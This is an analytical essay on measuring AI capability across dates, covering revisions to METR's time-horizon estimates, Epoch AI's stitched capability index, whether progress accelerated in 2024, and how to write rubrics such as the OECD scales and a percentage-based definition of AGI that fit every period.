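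METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised horizon measures a slightly different thing. It also notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. One exception is the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The old intervals are also a lenient standard, because they show how far an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the old tasks were still in use.

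The GPT-4 estimates may have been especially easy to shift. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Every GPT-4 estimate lies in that range, and when difficulty is almost flat, a small change in success rate can move the fitted horizon a long way. Fithian's analysis also implies that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 was therefore easier than it looks.

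The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision, but the first three points on the revised chart are still the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the curve combines results from two different tests. The effect here is probably small, because all the added tasks came from HCAST, where GPT-3's substitute had scored zero, and extra tasks that a model is certain to fail barely affect its horizon.

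The same revision gives growth of about 3.6 times a year since 2019, 7 times since 2023 or 17 times since 2024. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the current rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anyone who quotes a growth rate from METR needs to give the test version and the starting year.

The human times are another source of error, because METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas METR's change of tasks had shortened it by 21%. The trend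 seems to depend more on which tasks are in the test than on how accurately METR timed people doing them.

### The newest models reach the ceiling

Harder tasks postponed the ceiling by only a few months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

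The page has a changelog that helps readers find out what METR believed on a given day. The entry for 3 March 2026 says METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The mistake had affected METR's measurements, so the January estimates are probably not final. Elsewhere on the page, an answer to a common question still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the estimate from before the revision, so a reader could copy the old number without realising it had been revised.

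On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

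The increase from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 40 hours in late 2026 is 72,000-fold, or about 16 doublings averaging a little under six months each. This figure is rough because the two measurements come from different versions of the test.

Both news articles also misstate the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, when it was seven. Four months is close to the January revision's 131 days for models since 2023, so the reporters had probably attributed a later figure to 2025. This is an ordinary case of look-ahead leakage, and a forecaster who relied on either article for an as-of score would repeat the error.

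### A prompt discovered two years later

A tester who re-runs an old model has to decide which methods to allow. METR's test software lets models alternate between reasoning and action, a design researchers first described in 2022. METR tested davinci-002 with this software but plotted the result at GPT-3's release date in 2020. Its chart therefore shows re-measured scores at the models' release dates. The newer method made no difference for davinci-002, which failed all the longer tasks anyway.

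Elsewhere a later method made a large difference. The best-known case is "Let's think step by step", the sentence that Kojima and colleagues tested in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Its much-quoted effect on the MultiArith word problems belongs to text-davinci-002, and the original GPT-3 gained far less:

| Model | Plain prompt | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | about 3% | about 20% |
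| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The sentence raised GPT-3's score by about 17 points and text-davinci-002's by 61, so crediting GPT-3 with the 61-point gain confuses the two models. Under the rubric from the first section, the sentence on its own would not lift GPT-3 to Level 2, but switching to text-davinci-002 would.

The argument for crediting the gain to 2020 is that the model already had the ability, and any user with access could have typed the sentence that June. People who assess the dangers of a model have good reason to think this way, because a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot take it back when somebody finds a better prompt two years later. The developer has therefore also released the abilities that nobody has found yet.

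The case for 2022 is that nobody knew of the method before then, and simply trying the idea had not been enough to find it. Hendrycks and colleagues tried written-out solutions in 2021 and failed, and a careful reader of their paper would have concluded that the idea didn't work. Crediting the gain to 2020 would also mean that every method discovered later raises the 2020 score again, with no natural stopping point.

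The first section's rule, which leaves later methods out of a score dated June 2020, therefore still seems right, and the 20% belongs in a separate column for re-measured scores. This choice changes the measured rate of progress. With plain prompts throughout, the step from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 adds about 15 points on MultiArith. With the better prompt throughout, it adds 59. If each model gets only the methods known in its own year, it adds 76. All three figures are correct. They differ because the better prompt helps the newer model more than it helps GPT-3, and about 44 of the 76 points appear only when the newer model and the better prompt are combined.

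### The loss of old models

A model's re-measured score can keep rising only while somebody can still run the model. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with a copy can try a 2026 method on it. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so outsiders can't improve on the best score testers had reached by the time it withdrew the model. Comparing the two models' best scores would favour GPT-2, because people can keep improving its.

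Testers can reduce the loss by running a model on new tests before it is withdrawn, as METR did with the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview. But a full evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't try to cover every model. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A last-minute run also helps only with tests that already exist. OpenAI removed the original GPT-3 from its service in January 2024, before METR had written its short tasks, so nobody could have run the model on them in time.

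Keeping the models would solve this. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes future tests possible, but outside researchers can't use the weights unless the company lets them run the model or runs it for them. Testing also requires software that can run the old models. METR still had access to GPT-2 in January 2026 but left it out, partly because the new software could not run it without major changes.

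Keeping detailed records is the easiest way to make sure an old model can be rescored after a test changes. In its revision, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the content of 40. The other 115, about two-thirds of the original suite, kept the same content, though METR changed its estimate of how long 13 of them take people. A forecaster who has a withdrawn model's result on each task, not just its overall success rate, can recalculate the model's horizon on those 115 tasks with the corrected human times, without running the model again. If the model's full answers survive as well, the forecaster can also correct for faulty scoring.

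## Can scattered old results be joined into one series?

When a company withdraws an old model, the model's published test scores remain. Stitching uses these scores to place old and new models on one scale without running any of them again, linking them through the tests they share with the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed a way to do this for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI now uses it for the regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

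### The formula

The method is close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In that theory, a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the examiner estimates both from the answers. Ho and colleagues treat each AI model as a student and each benchmark as one large question with a percentage score:

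score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. It needs about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08.

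C, D and α are all unknown at the start, so a computer adjusts them together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores possible if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since more overlap gives better estimates. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models got suspiciously high or low ones. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

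Examiners normally work with the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used overall scores because many benchmarks have no published record of those answers. One drawback is that a benchmark's weight depends on how its makers package it. If they split it into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving every slope doesn't change them either. The researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of filling a blank in a sentence with one of two words, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero doesn't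 mean "no ability" on either scale, so the ratio of 2.65 to 1.60 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4.

### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose that three invented models, Old, Middle and New, have these scores on two benchmarks:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not run |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | not run | 73% |

For simplicity, we set both slopes to 1 and Hard's difficulty to 0. Undoing σ turns 73% into +1 and 27% into −1, so New is one unit above Hard, at 1, and Middle is one unit below it, at −1. Middle is also one unit above Easy, so Easy's difficulty is −2. Old is one unit below Easy, at −3. New is therefore four units above Old, even though no test was given to both.

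This result depends entirely on Middle. If its developer had trained it specially for tests like Hard, it might have scored 50% on Hard. Middle would then be at 0, Easy at −1 and Old at −2, so Old would look closer to New because of how Middle was trained. Real models also have specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

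The result also depends on the assumed slopes. If Easy's slope were 0.5, Easy would be two units below Middle and Old two units below Easy, which puts Old at −5. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so a real fit needs several models scored on both tests.

Suppose that a year later somebody tests a fourth model, Extra, which scores 27% on Hard, the same as Middle, but only 50% on Easy. Easy's difficulty would be −1 judging by Extra alone and −2 judging by Middle alone, so the best compromise is −1.5. Old's 27% on Easy still places Old one unit below Easy's difficulty, so Old's score rises from −3 to −2.5, although nobody has tested Old again or found a mistake in its result.

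A different zero point would not prevent this. If Easy were fixed at 0, Old would stay at −1 and New would drop from 3 to 2.5. With either zero point, the gap between Old and New shrinks from 4 units to 3.5, so the estimated rate of progress falls by an eighth.

### Published scores that moved

Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that ECI values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed", but the shifts can be large for weak models. The table compares Epoch AI's earlier scores, calculated with data up to December 2025, with its later scores, which include models released up to August 2026.

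| Model | Earlier vintage | Later vintage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.0 | 109.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |

All four models date from February and March 2023. GPT-4's score hardly changed, but its lead over LLaMA-7B shrank from 34 points to 30. One likely reason is that both fixed points, 130 and 150, are near the top of the scale, so small changes in the estimated slopes cause larger changes in the scores of the weakest models, which are far below them. Refitting may not explain the whole change, because some of these models may have gained new test results in the meantime, and the earlier fit included models from before 2023 that the later one left out.

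Estimates at the top of the scale are also likely to shift. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Those estimates should come down as better models take the tests.

### Fits with and without later data

A stitched score for an old model is a hindsight score if the fit includes results published after the as-of date, even if all the model's own results are old, because later results affect the estimated difficulty of the tests it took. To get an as-of score, a forecaster would have to remove all the later results and fit the formula again. The new fit has to re-estimate the difficulties and slopes, which depend on the evidence, but it can keep the formula and the rules for including models, which are part of the fixed rubric.

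In the example, Old scores −2.5 with all the data and −3 with the data available before anyone tested Extra. On the day of Old's release, when neither Middle nor Hard existed, nobody could have calculated how far Old was below Hard. Likewise, an as-of fit for GPT-3 in June 2020 could not have connected the tests of that time to the tests of 2026, because no model had yet taken both. Stitching can therefore give a hindsight score for an early date, but rarely an as-of score on a scale that includes today's tests.

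One of the ECI's fixed points is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so a fit that uses only the results available at any earlier date needs a different fixed point. An old benchmark such as WinoGrande would work for dates as far back as 2019.

Ho and colleagues report one backtest, a check of how well a method would have predicted events that have since happened. They took the trend in frontier scores up to the start of September 2024 and extended it in a straight line. Over the next year, models scored slightly above this line, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these that September, and Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that cutoff date to make the test hard.

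The paper describes a backtest that cuts off the trend line in September 2024, but it doesn't mention refitting the scores with only the results available then. Seventeen of the benchmarks it lists came out after that date, and results on them could have changed the scores of earlier models. The backtest is therefore evidence about straight-line forecasts made from today's estimates of past capability. A forecaster working in September 2024 would have had different estimates, and possibly a different trend.

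Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more thorough backtest with a similar limitation. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the early part of the record, checked their predictions against later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. This tests the curves fairly, but the ECI scores came from the index as it stood in 2026. A full test using only what was known at each point would need the date each benchmark result became public. Release dates are not enough, because people often test a model months or years after its release.

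### The early years

The joined series is weakest for the years before 2023. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives a total of 264 models. Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 because there are too few results, so the index has no score for GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues also start their main analysis in 2023. When they put back about 100 earlier results, the estimated growth of the frontier fell from 0.55 units a year to 0.42. Progress may really have been slower before 2023, but it is hard to be sure with only a handful of models from those years. Including the earlier results also increased the error in the September 2024 backtest.

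In the longer record, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.61 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 0.99, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The score used for GPT-3 came from text-davinci-001, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 would probably have scored lower, which would make the earlier step larger. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for these older models are especially unreliable.

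For a study of long-run trends, Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include models from before 2023 with as few as three results. Even then it found only two models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. Some of the added scores are almost useless on their own. OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from May 2022, scores 50, with a confidence interval from 10 to 119. That interval spans 109 points, while GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in that data, are 28 points apart.

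Many of the early scores also come from the companies that built the models. Epoch AI relies on developers' reports for 14 of its 59 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande. Developers can choose which results to publish and which prompts to use. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but most of those tests are recent, so they help least with the oldest models.

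Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers favour certain benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies had reported than on others. The difference is about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance. The check used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it provides little evidence about the early years.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which averages the results of several benchmarks, has a different weakness. The company labelled some scores for older models as estimates, pending its own tests, and it was unclear how it had arrived at them. Critics object that the early part of any trend drawn from the index therefore depends on numbers that outsiders can't check. Defenders reply that the estimates look reasonable, and that one such trend, the fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability,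 is much the same if it starts in July 2024, after which the company had tested most models itself. That is a good defence of the recent trend, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs the score of a particular model from 2022. That forecaster should leave out the unexplained estimates.

### The acceleration of 2024

The most prominent finding from stitched scores is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier scores. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI also found a bend in April 2024 in the longer ECI series, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

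That second estimate rests on just 17 record-setting models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. The first three all showed an acceleration. Two separate lines described it best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed steady progress. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning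 models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

The three measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can train models intensively. The acceleration is fairly well supported in those subjects, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Changes in the tests may also have contributed. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where newer models are strongest. If benchmark makers moved towards these subjects just as models improved at them, a scale that joins old and new benchmarks would exaggerate the improvement in general ability. The time horizons are only partly independent evidence, because METR also joined short, simple tasks to longer ones.

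### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Capability is accelerating if the score gains more units each year than the year before, so it matters whether a unit represents the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics object that this equality comes from the formula and that nobody has measured it.

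On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability, but only because of the shape of σ. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, the second rise counts for only about two-thirds as much as the first, because it is 15 percentage points rather than 23. The straight line fitted the scores about as well as σ did, so the benchmark results don't show which is right.

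The problem gets worse if each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve. The results then show little more than the order of the models, and the scale can be stretched or squeezed anywhere as long as that order stays the same. IQ has the same problem. Its designers chose the spacing of the scores, so the tests can't show that going from 85 to 100 is as large a gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

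The choice of scale can change the shape of a growth curve. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth on the ECI meant exponential growth in time horizons. Charts of both can be accurate, but neither shows whether AI capability itself is growing steadily or exponentially.

The order of the models is more reliable, because stretching the scale doesn't change it. Changes in the data also seem to affect it little. When Epoch AI refitted the index with the models from before 2023, the largest change in rank among its 149 models was Claude 3 Haiku's move from 97th to 102nd. The estimated growth rate is fairly stable too. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random sets of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks. But all these fits used the same curve,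 so their agreement doesn't answer the objection about the size of the steps.

Epoch AI argues in its defence that a growth rate means nothing by itself, but a change in the rate shows faster or slower progress. This is clearly right when the comparison covers the same part of the scale. If two companies both go from 130 to 140 and one takes half as long, that company was faster however the scale is stretched. The 2024 acceleration is harder to defend this way, because measuring it means comparing progress on a lower part of the scale with progress on a higher part. Something probably did change in 2024, since several measures show the same pattern, but the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed depends on the scale's steps being equal.

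Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by measuring progress in time. For example, they can ask how long a model with downloadable weights took to overtake GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first to do so in both vintages of the ECI, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-V2 had come within two points in May, so the true delay may have been closer to 14 months. This estimate still depends on the choice of benchmarks and on noisy scores, but it doesn't require a point at 100 to be worth the same as a point at 140.

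## How is a rubric written so that it fits every date?

Stitching needs test scores, and AI models from before 2023 have too few of them. A rubric can also draw on demonstrations, competition results and written descriptions, so it can cover earlier systems. The hard part is writing criteria that a rater can apply as fairly to a program from 1965 as to one from 2026.

### The price of light

A rubric that fits every date is easiest to write when the technology has a physical unit. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1994) studies lighting because people have always wanted illumination from it, even though the devices have changed completely. The lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A 60-watt bulb gives about 860 lumens, so it takes about 70 minutes to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

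Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists the efficiency of different lights:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Whale-oil candle (spermaceti) | 0.10 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

The fluorescent bulb is more than 1,100 times as efficient as the oil lamp. Nordhaus also calculated how long people had to work to get light. In the Paleolithic, 1,000 lumen-hours took about 58 hours of labour, mostly gathering wood, and by 1800 they took about five. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) uses this one scale from 100,000 BCE to 1992.

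The choice of scale can reverse a trend. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) describes two ways Nordhaus measured the price of light between 1800 and 1992. The price rose three- to fivefold when he added up the changing prices of the things people bought to make light, as a normal price index does, but fell more than a hundredfold when he measured it per lumen-hour. Nordhaus puts the gap between them at a factor of 900 to 1,600, which implies that light became roughly 300 times cheaper per lumen-hour.

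The price index tracks the prices of particular products, first candles, then lamp oil, then bulbs, so it misses most of the improvement each time people switch to something better. The lumen fits every date because its definition doesn't mention any device. It still leaves out smoke, smell and the risk of fire, so lighting has probably improved more than these figures suggest.

### Levels in place of units

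General capability has no standard unit like the lumen for light. METR's time horizon comes close, but one model's estimate fell by 57% when METR changed its tasks and software. Rubric writers therefore describe a series of levels in words, and raters decide which level a technology has reached.

A well-known example is the scale of technology readiness levels that NASA began to develop in the 1970s. It now has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space. At level 9, the finished system has worked in a real mission.

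Each level of the rubric describes what people have shown and under what conditions, so the same wording fits a heat shield from 1962 and a solar sail from 2026. This also makes past capability easier to score, because a rater who finds the first report of a successful test knows roughly when the technology reached that level.

NASA's readiness scale measures whether a technology works reliably in use, not how capable it is, so a tallow candle and a modern LED lamp would both be at the top. A capability rubric can borrow the scale's format, but its levels have to describe how difficult the tasks are.

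### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written scales of this kind for AI. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them over five years, ending with a review by 25 researchers. Each of the nine scales covers one human ability and has five levels. Level 1 is for problems AI has already solved, such as Google's retrieval of web pages, and level 5 is for AI that can do everything the human ability includes. The OECD chose human abilities as its reference point because they change much more slowly than benchmarks.

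The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best AI systems as of November 2024. It places four capabilities at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It places five at level 2: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and intended to cover the AI agents of 2025 in its next edition.

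The two chapters give different rules for reaching a level. In the overview, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects of the capability", while in the chapter on methods it must possess all of them. Language models had most of the abilities at level 3 of the language scale, but they reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn as they went along. The OECD applied the "most" rule and gave them level 3, but they would have been at level 2 under the "all" rule.

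Both rules require reliable performance. In vision, the experts knew of a few systems with some level 4 abilities, but none was reliable enough for the rating. This safeguard matters even more for older dates, where the surviving evidence may be a developer's best demonstration.

A rating also depends on which systems count. The OECD considers every type of AI, and its example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that found surprising strategies in board games. It rates typical language models at level 2. By these criteria, AI reached level 3 in creativity by 2017 and was still at level 3 seven years later, although language models had since learned to write stories and poems.

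The scales also differ in how they treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. The knowledge scale puts solving it at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to make the scales consistent in a later version, which could change some ratings even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

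### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each system a percentage score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. A system that meets all of the paper's criteria scores 100%.

Their ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human intelligence tests. Each domain is worth 10 points:

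| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain consists of smaller tasks. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic is worth two points, one for calculations with numbers of up to five digits and one for simple word problems. The paper also sets conditions for many of the tests. Testers have to turn off search tools for questions about common sense but leave them on for questions about current affairs. To test long-term memory, they have to start a new session so that the model can't reread the conversation.

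Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 58% in an early version of their paper. The summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the four scores in the detailed table were 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. The later version has 4 in both places, so the extra point was probably a slip and not a different judgement of GPT-5.

### Where GPT-4's 27% came from

The paper doesn't explain how its team tested GPT-4, and it includes no raw results. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which says that the team tested both models "with targeted benchmarks" in all ten domains. This suggests that at least part of GPT-4's score came from new tests. But for spatial reasoning and spatial memory, the article compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, more than a year after GPT-4.

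A rubric should state whether it covers everything a developer has announced or only what outsiders can use. Hendrycks and colleagues could score GPT-4 zero on some abilities without a test. For example, they gave it zero for visual processing because it "had no ability to perceive or generate images". That was true of the version most customers could use in March 2023, but OpenAI had already announced that GPT-4 could accept images.

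GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Images and sound account for 12 of those points: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 in working memory. A forecaster who treats all 30 points as a gain in reasoning would greatly overstate that gain, since on-the-spot reasoning contributed only 7.

It is better to treat the 27% as a mixture of re-measured and hindsight scores than as an as-of score for March 2023. All five tests that the paper names for visual reasoning date from 2024 or 2025, after GPT-4 came out. There are also few scores from which to draw a trend. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still mentioned scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

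### Other ways to average

The total is a simple average of the ten domains, so a high score in one can make up for a zero in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a system often limits the whole. Fourati recalculates the totals with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

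Here s1 to s10 are the domain scores as fractions of 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the total down harder. At p = 0, where the formula itself doesn't work, the geometric mean takes its place, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The results use the early 58% for GPT-5:

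| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, p = 1 | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric, p = 0 | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic, p = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ordinary average and more than three times as high on Fourati's measure, using the same test results.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on an arbitrary choice. Its score for long-term memory storage is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001. Using 0.01 instead would give GPT-5 39%. The geometric mean also exaggerates progress from zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, a case that Fourati considers, the ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

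Fourati defends the new measure by noting that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles on which different versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The objection to the ordinary average is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten domain scores.

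For a historical series, the ordinary average is a better choice than the harmonic mean because it rises whenever any domain improves. The harmonic mean is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would surely be zero for every earlier GPT model. If the domain scores are public, readers who prefer a stricter average can calculate it themselves.

### Writing criteria that last

Level 2 of the mathematics rubric in the first section was "grade-school word problems that take several steps". Raters would need something more precise, such as this:

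> The system reads new grade-school word problems in ordinary English that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. It answers more than half of at least 200 problems exactly right. It gets one attempt at each, without a calculator, a search tool or human help. Testers may use any prompting or training method published by the as-of date.

A rater can apply a criterion to very different systems if the criterion describes a task and doesn't mention language models. In 1964, Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved algebra word problems written in a restricted form of English. It would fail a criterion that required solving word problems in ordinary English, because it couldn't handle most ordinary wording, but a rater could still apply that criterion to it. "Follows a written prompt" would make little sense as a criterion for a program of that period.

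The rubric also names no benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe tasks and let testers use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the rubric usable when a benchmark leaks into training data or turns out to be full of errors. But raters may use an easy test for one date and a hard one for another. A reasonable compromise is to fix the task and the threshold, then record which test each score relies on.

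Private tests cause a different problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use two secret sets of visual puzzles to score induction, which is finding the rule behind a pattern. The secrecy guards against contamination, but other researchers can't use the puzzles to score more models, and nobody can give them to a model that is no longer available.

Some questions have different answers at different dates. The examples in *A Definition of AGI* include who the president of the United States is and whether Microsoft is worth more than five trillion dollars. A rater who scores the technology of 2020 has to mark its answers against the facts of 2020.

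The threshold should leave room for error. With 200 problems, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction, so a system that gets 52% has not clearly passed a 50% threshold. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep a capable system below a very high threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score above 95% on GSM8K as sufficient for both arithmetic points. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they checked. A model that solved the other 274 but never matched the key on those 26 would score only 91%.

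Test conditions can matter as much as the threshold. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports two scores for OpenAI's Astra model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the software that the test's organisers provide and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which improved its memory. With a threshold of 80%, Astra would pass or fail depending on which software it used, and a careless rubric might not specify that.

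The writers should finalize the criteria before they look up the evidence for any date. Otherwise they may, perhaps unintentionally, set a threshold just below a result they already know. Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out. Nothing suggests that they adjusted it to fit GPT-5's results, but a reader can't rule that out. Publishing a dated copy of the rubric before scoring starts would show that the criteria were set first.

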